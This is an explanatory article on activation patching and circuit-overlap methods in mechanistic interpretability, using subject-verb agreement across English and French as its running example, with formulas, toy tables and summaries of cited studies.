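# Swapping activations between prompts to test whether a language model uses the same mechanism

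## Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. A researcher runs a language model on one text, saves some of the numbers it computes, and inserts them into a run on another text. If the output changes, the inserted numbers affected it. Researchers also use the names interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis, and *swap* is a shorter word for all of these.

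Swapping activations can help test whether a model does the same task in the same way when the language or prompt format changes. For example, someone might ask a grammar question in English and in French, or a geography question in open and multiple-choice form. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) study this problem across fifteen languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, and *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studies it across prompting styles. The answer matters in practice because, as Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, analyses and interventions that researchers develop in one language may fail in another if the model computes differently in the two.

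### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Any value it computes along the way is an activation.

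The vector at one token position, as it develops from layer to layer, is the residual stream of that position. Each layer adds something to it and passes the sum on. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a simplified equation for this. At one token position, with *x* for the residual stream, it amounts to

$$x_{\text{after the layer}} = x_{\text{before the layer}} + \Delta_{\text{heads}} + \Delta_{\text{MLP}}$$

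where the two added terms come from the two kinds of component in a layer.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head at the last word of a sentence can read the residual streams of that word and every word before it, but not those of later words. It can give some of these streams more weight than others, and it adds the result to the stream at the last word.

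The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the residual stream and, when active, adds its own vector to the stream. Researchers call taking input from the stream "reading" and adding to it "writing".

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce longer text, it appends the chosen token and runs again.

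*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The largest contribution comes from one attention head in layer 13. At the last position before the verb, this head writes a vector that points in one direction when the subject is plural and in the opposite direction when it is singular. A single neuron in the MLP of the same layer responds to this vector. When the neuron's value is positive, it raises the scores of "are" and "were"; when negative, it raises those of "is", "has" and "was". Other heads and neurons also contribute, but this head and neuron are the core of the mechanism.

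### One swap, step by step

A competent model continues "The key near the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys near the cabinet" with "are". To find out where the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural, a researcher can copy an activation from a run on the plural prompt, called the source, into a run on the singular prompt, called the base. The researcher also has to choose which activation to replace by specifying a layer, a token position and a component. This location is called the site, and here it could be the residual stream after layer 2 at the subject noun.

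1. Run the model on the source, "The keys near the cabinet", and store the activation at the site.
2. Run the model on the base, "The key near the cabinet", and note the probabilities of "is" and "are". Without interference "is" wins.
3. Run the base again as far as the site. Replace the activation there with the stored one from "keys".
4. Let the model compute everything that comes after the site in the usual way.
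5. Read the next-token probabilities. If "are" now beats "is", the stored activation was enough to make the model treat the subject as plural.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe much the same procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and recommend repeating it over many sites. They call the base the "destination". Other researchers often call it the "target" or, depending on the direction of the experiment, the "clean" or "corrupted" prompt.

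The finished run in step 4 mixes information from both prompts. The new vector at the noun affects that position in all later layers, and it affects later words through the attention heads of those layers. But the vectors at "near", "the" and "cabinet" keep whatever they had already collected from the singular "key" before the swap. So a swap at the noun can come too late, after later positions have already collected the information. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, observed this in small models that they trained on altered versions of English, in which a separate marker shows the number of the verb. With a singular base and a plural source, swaps at the subject made the models predict the plural marker up to about layer 3. In later layers, swaps worked at the last token before the marker instead. Boguraev and colleagues found a similar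 shift in four larger multilingual models, where the effective position moved from early words in early layers to the final position in late layers.

### Changing the condition

So far the base and source have shared a condition, so the experiment is a within-condition swap. For a cross-condition swap, the researcher keeps the English singular base and uses the French plural "Les clés près de l'armoire" as the source, which a competent model continues with "sont". The five steps stay the same, but the two prompts need corresponding sites. Because a phrase may take more tokens in one language than in the other, Boguraev and colleagues match grammatical slots, such as subject and preposition, and pool the activations where a slot covers several tokens.

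The interpretation of the result changes more. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a swap can only reveal the effect of whatever differs between its two prompts. "Key" and "keys" differ only in number, while the French plural and the English singular differ in both number and language. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, which isolates language, inserting activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum into the English one would show where the model keeps track of the prompt's language. When both number and language differ, several outputs are possible.

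| Next word after the swap | What would explain it |
|---|---|
| is | Nothing that matters for the verb crossed over at this site |
| are | The plural crossed over and the English run supplied the language |
| sont | The plural and the language crossed over together |
| est | The language crossed over and the number did not |
| some unrelated word | The French activation disrupted the English run |

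If the model answers "are", it must have combined the number from the French run with the language of the English run, since neither sentence leads to that word on its own. "Sont" is harder to interpret. Close to the output, the French activation may already hold the finished French answer, so moving it reveals little about how the model arrived at it. One way to avoid this problem is to swap only the part of the activation that carries number. Boguraev and colleagues do something similar. They learn a single direction for number in one language, then test whether swaps along that direction also work between sentences in another language.

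Under the shared-mechanism hypothesis, a given site carries the same variable in the same code in both conditions, and the same later components read it. In the key sentences, the variable is the subject's number. The code is how the activation represents that number, such as the line in Gemma 2B with plural at one end and singular at the other. The later components, such as the neuron that favours "are", turn the number into a verb form.

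Two prompts can share one part of a mechanism without sharing the rest. A model might represent grammatical number at the same site in English and French but along unrelated directions, so the neuron that responds to number for English verbs would not respond to a French plural. Or the two languages might share a code that different neurons read in each language. Swapping a French activation into an English prompt would then succeed, because the English neurons can use the French signal, even though French sentences normally rely on other neurons. A successful swap is therefore better evidence that the languages share a code than that they share the components that read it.

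The hypothesis concerns a particular site rather than the whole model because some parts of the computation must differ between languages. Near the input, a bilingual model has to process "clés" and "keys" as different tokens, and near the output it has to choose "sont" in one language and "are" in the other. The hypothesis might therefore hold for the last position in a middle layer and fail for every site in the first few layers. It might also hold for one variable and fail for another, since a model may share its code for number across languages but have separate codes for gender.

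### Why equal answers leave the question open

A model that gets "are" and "sont" right can do the task in both languages, and Boguraev and colleagues treat this ability as a prerequisite for an experiment. Before any swap, they tested their four models on the sentence templates of every language, and accuracy was at least 90 per cent in 115 of 128 cases. This accuracy could come from either one mechanism for grammatical number shared by all the languages or a separate one for each.

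Neural networks can behave identically but use different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at the moment of response. One passes signals round in loops and the other passes them down a chain. No number of tests that set the input and read the output at that moment can tell them apart, but recording a single unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The team also trained 30 recurrent networks, all to 100 per cent accuracy, to track whether a sequence contains an odd or an even number of ones. They swapped the activations of every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest set that carried the answer. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

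Those comparisons are between separate networks, so they prove only that equal behaviour *can* hide different mechanisms. Evidence from variants of a single task is closer to the case of two conditions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 32 variants of four tasks, an account of the mechanism that fitted one variant often failed on another. In arithmetic and sequence completion, however, for any two variants, the account of at least one also fitted the other, so a change of wording does not always change the mechanism.

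The "account of the mechanism" in such studies is usually a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that the researcher claims produces a certain behaviour. For verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a circuit would contain the head that writes grammatical number, the neurons that read it, and whatever else the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers seldom claim to have found the smallest such subset, only a sufficient one.

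Faithfulness measures whether it is. The researcher leaves the circuit alone and replaces the activations everywhere else with uninformative ones, for instance averages over many prompts, or activations from prompts in which the subject's number varies. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains. With *m* as the measure of behaviour, a common way to put a number on it is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing intact})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing intact})}$$

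Suppose the whole model scores the correct verb 4 logits above the wrong one on average, the circuit alone scores it 3 logits above, and the gap is 0 when the researcher replaces every activation. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.75. Faithfulness is specific to a set of prompts, so an English circuit with a faithfulness of 0.75 may have a much lower faithfulness on French prompts. Two circuits that are each highly faithful in their own language may also have few components in common.

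### Three views of what counts as evidence

Researchers disagree about how to get from here to a verdict on whether two conditions share a mechanism.

Some researchers judge whether a model uses the same mechanism in two conditions by finding which components matter in each and comparing them, often with an overlap score, the share of components that two circuits have in common. Gidi and colleagues took a similar approach, measuring how much each attention head contributes to verb agreement in 29 languages and then correlating the resulting maps between languages. They patched activations only within one language at a time, which let them keep the two prompts of each pair aligned token by token. The reasoning is that a model which uses the same heads for the same job in Spanish and Italian is probably doing the same thing with them. This inference can fail because a head can take part in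 both languages and write a different signal in each.

Others test whether the mechanism is the same by swapping activations. If an activation from a French sentence makes the model continue an English sentence with "are", it has functioned as an English plural inside the English computation, which no list of components could establish. This view depends on careful scoring and controls that rule out accidental effects.

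Sceptics distrust swaps between unlike prompts because inserting a French vector midway through an English run may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. They call the difference from ordinary activations divergence. Zhao warns that an inserted value may be incompatible with its new context, so a failed swap does not prove the activation irrelevant. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative signs that certain ways of corrupting a prompt push a model into abnormal behaviour, and suggested that conclusions from such experiments may be unreliable, though it did not study swaps between languages. A successful swap is also open to doubt, because the inserted activation may have changed the verb by a route through the later layers that neither sentence uses on its own.

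## The case for judging by shared parts

Researchers who compare circuits count the parts that two conditions share, without swapping activations between them. If a model relies on nearly the same few hundred connections, out of more than a million, to make verbs agree in English and in French, the overlap is probably not a coincidence. The strength of this argument depends on how researchers find the connections and what they compare the count with.

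### Finding a circuit

For circuit discovery, researchers treat a transformer as a network whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream.

The researcher collects many pairs of prompts within one condition, such as "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet", and picks a measure *m*, such as the score of "are" minus the score of "is". To test one edge, a connection between two components, they replace only what the sending component contributes to the receiving component's input with the value from the other prompt, and record how far *m* moves. Every edge needs a separate run. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted about 1.46 million candidate edges for one task in Google's Gemma-3-12B.

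Most researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. For an edge from a sender *S* to a receiver *R*, the estimate is

$$\text{score}(S \to R) = (S_{\text{source}} - S_{\text{base}}) \cdot \nabla_R\, m$$

The bracket is the difference between the sender's outputs in the two runs. The gradient is how fast *m* changes with the receiver's input. If the sender writes two more units of "plural" in the source run, and each extra unit at the receiver raises *m* by 0.5, the edge scores 1. One backward pass gives the gradients for all receivers, so a few passes per prompt pair are enough to score every edge.

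This shortcut assumes that the model responds in proportion to the change, which is often untrue. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a common refinement, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs. Researchers then combine the scores across prompts, rank the edges or nodes by size of score, and keep the highest-ranked ones, for example the top 200 edges or the top 10 per cent of nodes. A faithfulness test checks whether this small part of the model is enough to reproduce the behaviour. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task that Feldhus and colleagues traced, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the behaviour.

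### Counting what two circuits share

The usual overlap score is intersection over union, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For circuits *A* and *B*, with edge sets *E* and node sets *N*, it is

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{edge}} = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{node}} = \frac{|N_A \cap N_B|}{|N_A \cup N_B|}$$

Suppose a toy model has 100 components connected by 1,000 edges. Its English and French circuits each contain 100 edges and touch 30 components, and they share 60 edges and 24 components. Some of this overlap would arise by chance. Two random sets of *k* parts from a total of *n* share *k*²/*n* parts on average, so the expected overlap, measured as shared parts divided by all distinct parts in the two sets, is roughly *k*/(2*n* − *k*).

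| | Edges | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the model | 1,000 | 100 |
| Parts in each circuit | 100 | 30 |
| Parts in both circuits | 60 | 24 |
| Overlap score | 60/140 = 0.43 | 24/36 = 0.67 |
| Parts shared by chance | 10 | 9 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 10/190 = 0.05 | 9/51 = 0.18 |

The node score is higher, but the edge score is much further above chance. Edge overlap is also stricter, because two circuits can use the same heads and connect them differently. When Feldhus and colleagues found circuits in Gemma-3-27B using two samples of prompts for the same task, the circuits shared 65 per cent of their nodes but only 34 per cent of their edges. They suspect that larger models have several equivalent routes between the same components.

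Random sets are a weak baseline, however, because some components matter for almost everything a model does. An early result illustrates the problem. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from OpenAI. In indirect object identification, the model has to continue a text like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other task asks about the colours of objects. According to Li and Subramani, the two circuits had 78 per cent of their attention heads in common, which Merullo and colleagues took as evidence of a shared algorithm. (As an intersection over union, 78 per cent in common would be 0.64 for circuits of equal size.)

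Li and Subramani object that the same number could appear if both tasks needed parts that every task needs. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. When they used EAP-IG and treated heads and whole MLPs as the parts, the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Random circuits containing a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05. Most of the shared parts were MLPs. When they used individual neurons instead, overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks, except for two sets of questions from the same science benchmark. A useful baseline is therefore the overlap with an unrelated task, measured with the same type of part and the same method.

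Circuit discovery is noisy, so even two samples of prompts from the same condition give somewhat different circuits. To estimate a ceiling, researchers can split the prompts from one condition into random halves, find a circuit in each half, and measure the overlap. They can then compare the overlap between English and French with this ceiling instead of with a perfect 1.

### Why shared parts might settle the question

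To run a swap, a researcher has to guess which variable a site carries, write prompts that differ in that variable, and predict the next word after the swap. This is fairly easy when the variable is singular versus plural. For a model that grades essays, it is much less clear what the activation at the last token in layer 20 should represent. Circuit discovery needs only prompts with different outputs and a way to measure the difference, so a researcher can compare two conditions without first knowing what any component represents.

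Measuring overlap also covers the whole computation. A swap at one site can succeed even when the processing before and after it differs greatly, whereas a comparison of circuits includes the heads that gather information, the MLPs that transform it and the connections between them. Researchers can calculate the overlap layer by layer to find where two conditions diverge.

Judging by shared parts also removes most of the worry about artificial states. Plain gradient scoring runs the model only on ordinary prompts. Exact patching mixes two runs, but their prompts are in the same language and usually differ by a word or two. EAP-IG does run the model on inputs that lie between two real texts, and a faithfulness test replaces activations almost everywhere, but both are used to find or check one circuit at a time. Comparing the circuits between conditions requires no further intervention.

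### Rewording the instructions

Feldhus and colleagues studied language models that grade text, a common use in which the answer format can change the verdict. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Before comparing formats, the team needed to know how much a circuit changes when only the wording changes.

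They found circuits for rating grammar, inference (whether one statement follows from another) and the similarity of two sentences, then repeated the search with new prompts. One version reworded the instruction, for instance from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to a request to rate its grammatical acceptability. Another also renamed the labels in the prompt, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:". The best-known figure comes from the inference task in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where the 200-edge circuits for the original and reworded prompts overlapped by 74.9 per cent. If the circuits are the same size, about 86 of every 100 edges appear in both. The team estimated a split-half ceiling of 65 to 70 per cent and a random floor below 5 per cent.

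The other cases are more mixed. These are the percentage edge overlaps for 100-edge circuits, beside the split-half figures for the same size.

| Model and task | Reworded | Reworded, labels renamed | Two halves of the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 67.6 | 50.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 74.0 | 48.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 59.6 | 31.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 56.2 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
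| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 53.6 | 43.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 59.4 | 45.6 | 77.2 |

On average, circuits overlap by 62 per cent after rewording and 65 per cent after splitting the data, which supports the team's conclusion that rewording matters about as much as drawing a new sample. But both similarity rows fall more than 15 points below the split-half ceiling, and two other rows exceed it, so the ceiling is only approximate. It is also too low, because each half has fewer prompts and so gives a noisier circuit than the full data would. Feldhus and colleagues apply a standard statistical correction for this in their layer-by-layer analysis, but not to these figures.

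Renaming the labels has a larger effect and brings the average down to 42 per cent. That is far above the random floor, which is at most 7 per cent at this size, but within the 24 to 49 per cent range that the team gives for the overlap between *different* judging tasks. The team suggests that some of the edges depend on the labels themselves. On the strictest reading of these scores, changing "Sentence:" to "Input:" can alter a circuit as much as changing the task does, which seems implausible as a claim about mechanisms.

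Feldhus and colleagues also compared a circuit for rating sentences from 1 to 5 with one for yes-or-no verdicts on the same sentences. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three appeared in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit. They interpret the shared components, which include MLPs as well as the three heads, as an evaluator that both formats use, and the rest as components for producing a particular kind of answer. They support this by moving activations between formats. The 14 unshared heads are hard to interpret from overlap alone because this is the least stable of the six cases above. Circuits found from two halves of the same data shared only 35 per cent of their edges, so some of those heads may be noise. The layer-by-layer comparison for the similarity task is more informative. Across the models,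 overlap between the two formats is about as high as overlap between different rating tasks through the middle layers, but lower in the last ones, where the model has to choose between a digit and a word.

### Changing the sentence itself

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a much sharper division. The paper identified a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, written from many sentence templates. It then compared every pair of circuits at a size where average faithfulness was high. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Noise cannot explain this result, because it would have lowered the overlap within the groups too.

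Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to obtain because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They saw the same dependence on templates in two other tasks, indirect object identification and choosing a later year, and in another small model, Pythia-160M.

Their templates differ in more than style. In "The key from the cabinets", the verb has to agree with the first noun, not the nearer one. In "The keys that the cabinet", the next verb agrees with the noun right before it. A person would call both subject-verb agreement, but a model could get the second right with a simple rule about the nearest noun. Some of the division may therefore reflect different problems rather than different solutions to one problem. Feldhus and colleagues paraphrased only the instructions around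 the sentences, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether circuits merge in models with mostly zero weights. As the number of non-zero weights fell, the overlap between templates of the same task rose. But the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the team did not count the increase as evidence of a unified mechanism.

### English and Chinese

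*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for shared parts across languages. It compares English and Chinese on one task that works the same way in both languages and one that works differently in each.

The first was indirect object identification, with the prompts translated into Chinese. The multilingual model BLOOM-560M scored the correct name above the wrong one in 100 per cent of English prompts and 95 per cent of Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each attention head made a sizeable contribution over 50 examples in each language. Across heads, the correlation between English and Chinese was 0.72. As a floor, they compared the English task with an English past-tense task and found a correlation of 0.48. These correlations are not comparable with the overlap percentages above, and the team did not report a ceiling.

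Earlier research had identified the roles of heads in this task. Some detect the repeated name, others stop the model from attending to it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Zhang and colleagues also patched individual heads in BLOOM to check what each one did, and found that most of the important heads had the same role in both languages. This partly answers the objection that a head could take part in both circuits while doing something different in each.

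The team then compared two models trained separately, GPT-2 small on English and a distilled version of CPM on Chinese. Both used nearly the same sequence of roles, but GPT-2 had heads that lower the scores of names, and the Chinese model instead had heads that suppress repeated words. Separate models cannot share parts, so these two share only an algorithm. One model could therefore also run the same algorithm twice, in separate heads for each language. The evidence against this in BLOOM is that the same heads do the task in both languages.

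For the other task, the team used Qwen2-0.5B-instruct and prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which calls for "walked". Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, so in Chinese the model only has to repeat the verb. Heads in layer 21 that copy the verb were important in both languages. When the researchers set the output of these heads to zero, the correct verb fell in the model's ranking by an average of about 140 places in English and 200 in Chinese. Two heads in layer 19 that favour past-tense forms mattered mainly in English, as did the last few MLP layers. Without those MLP layers, the model ranked the past form above the present in 47 per cent of English cases, down from 97 per cent, and ranked the correct verb first in 18 per cent, down from 58 per cent. In Chinese, the share of cases in which it ranked the correct verb first stayed at about 25 per cent.

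The overlap view would predict this pattern, with shared parts for the shared step and separate parts for the step that only English needs. But the Chinese result comes from a task that the model gets wrong about three times in four, and the circuit for such a task may be a poor guide to how the model would succeed at it.

### Cut-offs and noise

The obvious objection to overlap scores is that they depend on how many top-ranked edges the researcher chooses to keep. If both circuits in the toy model grew from 100 to 500 edges, chance alone would raise the expected overlap from 0.05 to 0.33. The choice can also change the conclusion in real data. For Qwen2.5-7B on the similarity task with renamed labels, overlap was 18 per cent at 50 edges, 32 per cent at 100 and 42 per cent at 200. The 50-edge circuits look less alike than the circuits for two different judging tasks, while the 200-edge circuits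 look about as similar.

Supporters of the overlap view reply that researchers should report the score at many sizes, with a ceiling and a floor at each, to separate robust results from fragile ones. For example, when Feldhus and colleagues reworded the inference prompt, the overlap in Qwen2.5-7B was 67, 74 and 75 per cent at the same three sizes.

Using more prompts can also remove some of the noise that comes from the choice of prompts. For Gemma-3-12B's ratings of Yelp reviews, the split-half overlap rose from 22 per cent with 145 prompt pairs to 46.5 per cent with 500. Better scoring helps as well. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and compared the resulting circuits. Their method, which weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step, gave circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable.

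The choice of discovery method is a harder problem. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another gradient-based method on the same tasks and models, and the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more than twice as much. Feldhus and colleagues compared their gradient method with an older one that tests edges one at a time, and the two shared only 2 to 3 per cent of their edges, though this was on ten prompt pairs.

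Using the same method in both conditions makes the comparison fair, but it does not remove the method's biases. If the method tends to pick the same MLPs for any prompt, English and French will appear to share a mechanism whether or not they do. Running the method on an unrelated task can expose this bias, and a second method can show whether the conclusion depends on the first. Feldhus and colleagues repeated their analysis with a variant of their gradient method. The components the variant assigned to the shared evaluator had an average overlap of 0.54 with those from the original method, well above chance but far from identical.

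## The case for judging by swapped activations

A model can use the same parts in two conditions to carry either the same signal or different ones. A researcher can distinguish these cases by swapping activations, but only after working out precisely what the output should be.

### Predicting the result

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a formal test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They start with a short program that might describe how a network solves a task, then look for sites in the network that behave like the program's variables. Their first example is a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The program stores *x* + *y* in a variable *T*, then adds *z*. They hypothesize that some site in the network holds *T*.

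Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the program, *T* is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. If the researcher replaces the base's *T* with the source's, the program returns 9 + 3 = 12. So if the site holds *T*, the network should also answer 12 after a swap there. If the site holds only *x*, the network should answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it holds the finished sum, the answer should be 15, and if it holds nothing the network uses, the answer should stay at 6.

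With *N* for the network, *P* for the program, *L* for the site, *V* for the variable, *b* for the base and *s* for the source, the hypothesis is

$$N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

The left side is the network's output on the base when the activation at *L* comes from the source run. The right side is the program's output on the base when *V* has the value it takes for the source. Real networks rarely satisfy this for every pair of inputs, so researchers report the share of pairs that do. They call it interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

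$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{L \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = P_{V \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an IIA of 1 for every variable means that every possible swap has the same effect in the network as in the program.

The choice of pairs affects the score. If the base and source are both singular, the program predicts no change, so a swap at an irrelevant site counts as a success. With randomly drawn subjects, half singular and half plural, such a site would score about 50 per cent. Geiger and colleagues therefore focus on what they call impactful pairs, in which the swap changes the program's output.

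For verb agreement, the program looks up the verb from two variables, the subject's number and the language. Under the shared-mechanism hypothesis, swapping activations from a French prompt into an English one at the right site changes only the number. The program therefore predicts "are" when the French subject is plural and the English subject is singular.

### Swapping part of an activation

In practice, one activation carries many variables, and they rarely correspond to individual neurons. Suppose a site has only two neurons, *n*₁ and *n*₂. The later layers read grammatical number as 0.6*n*₁ + 0.8*n*₂, where positive means plural, and language as 0.8*n*₁ − 0.6*n*₂, where positive means English.

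| Activation | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | Number | Language | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English singular (base) | 0.2 | −1.4 | −1 | +1 | is |
| French plural (source) | −0.2 | 1.4 | +1 | −1 | sont |
| Base with the source's *n*₁ | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.24 | +0.68 | is |
| Base with the source's *n*₂ | 0.2 | 1.4 | +1.24 | −0.68 | sont |
| Base with the source's number | 1.4 | 0.2 | +1 | +1 | are |

Neither neuron works on its own, and swapping both only turns the base into the source. The last row comes from moving the base activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) until its number matches the source's. In general, the subspace swap is

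$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The rows of the matrix *R* are the directions to swap, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Multiplying by *R* gives the difference between the source and base along those directions, and multiplying that difference by *R*ᵀ turns it back into a change in the activation. The rest of the base activation, at right angles to those directions, stays the same. *ReFT* (2024), a method for adapting language models by editing their activations, builds on the same formula.

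Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a network that fails the test in the same way as the toy example. It has two hidden neurons, decides whether two inputs are both true, and gets all four possible input pairs right. When they swapped the activation of a single hidden neuron, the result did not match the program, but after they rotated the axes by 20 degrees, every swap matched it.

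Nobody knows the right rotation for a real model in advance, so the same paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. For number in English, DAS works like this:

1. Choose a site and how many directions to swap, and start with an arbitrary *R*.
2. Draw pairs of English sentences and use the program to work out which verb should follow each swap.
3. Run the swaps with the current *R* and measure how much probability the model gives to those verbs.
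4. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to raise that probability. The model's own weights stay frozen, so training can only change which part of the activation crosses over.
5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

The researcher has to find the right number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number too.

To test for a shared mechanism, the researcher learns *R* from English pairs alone, freezes it, and then swaps activations from French prompts into English ones. Training on French-to-English pairs would make the test weaker, because DAS could find a direction that makes those swaps work even though neither language relies on it. When *R* is learned only from English, a swap from French can succeed only if the French activation already encodes the information the way English activations do.

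### Scoring a French-to-English swap

Swapping activations from the French plural sentence into the English singular one succeeds only if the model then predicts "are". If it predicts something else, the next step depends on the kind of failure.

If the model still outputs "is" after a French plural activation is swapped into the English run, the researcher should first check that an English plural activation at the same site produces "are". If it does, a French-to-French swap can show whether the model stores number at this site when it processes French. If that swap also works, the two languages probably store number at the same site but encode it differently.

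Swapping a whole activation near the output should produce "sont." If a subspace swap produces it, that suggests the chosen directions also carry information about language, so the researcher might try fewer directions or an earlier layer.

If the model outputs an unrelated word, such as "the", after the swap, the two positions may not correspond, or the later layers may be unable to use the inserted vector. This outcome is not evidence for or against a shared code.

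A score that only compares "is" with "are" would miss the last two outcomes, since a model that ranks "sont" first can still rank "are" above "is". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares only the scores of pronouns, because a word like "the" is sometimes more probable than any pronoun. That is reasonable for studying which pronoun a model prefers, but for a cross-condition swap we also need to record which word the model ranked first.

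Here are invented results for 100 swaps of each kind, all into English singular sentences.

| Next word | English plural source | French plural source | Unrelated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 92 | 69 | 5 |
| is | 6 | 14 | 83 |
| sont | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| another word | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The English source gives a ceiling of 92 per cent, and the unrelated source gives a floor of 5 per cent. The French source's position between them is

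$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{IIA}_{\text{French}} - \text{IIA}_{\text{unrelated}}}{\text{IIA}_{\text{English}} - \text{IIA}_{\text{unrelated}}} = \frac{69 - 5}{92 - 5} = 0.74$$

A French plural is about three-quarters as effective as an English one. This could mean that the two codes match fully in some sentences and not at all in others, or that they match partly in every sentence. Separate scores for each sentence template would help tell these apart.

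The ratio can also be high when the site barely affects the verb in either language. If the English source gave 12 per cent, the French one 10 and the unrelated one 5, transfer would be 0.71. Researchers should therefore report all three percentages next to the ratio. They also need enough pairs. If the 69 per cent came from 200 swaps, sampling error alone would give it a range of about 63 to 75 per cent, and transfer a range of about 0.66 to 0.81.

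### Controls

The within-condition swap is the most important control because it shows how well a swap at this site can work. If English-to-English swaps succeeded only 70 per cent of the time, a 69 per cent success rate for French-to-English swaps would be nearly as good as possible. French-to-French swaps are also useful because they help show whether the French activation contains the plural, and a swap can't transfer a plural that isn't there.

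An unrelated source, such as a sentence from a recipe, shows how often disruption alone produces "are". A mismatched source is a stricter control. "La clé près de l'armoire" is French but singular, so the program predicts that "is" will stay. If this source produces "are" as often as the French plural does, the swap's effect comes from the language, not the number.

A third control swaps the same amount of information at a random site or along random directions. Random directions are too easy to beat when DAS learned the direction being tested, because DAS searches for directions that work. Geiger and colleagues tested whether the search alone could raise IIA by running DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A direction learned in a large model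 should therefore have a higher IIA than one the same search finds in a network with random weights.

Another control is to test the direction on a different task. If the English number direction also changes verb tense, it probably carries something broader than number. Trinley and colleagues used this kind of control on short texts in which a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model has to supply the technician's pronoun. A model that tracks who uses which pronoun should produce "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun should produce "she", and one that relies on a stereotype should produce "he". The team learned a separate set of directions for each mechanism, and all three sets could change which pronoun the model produced.

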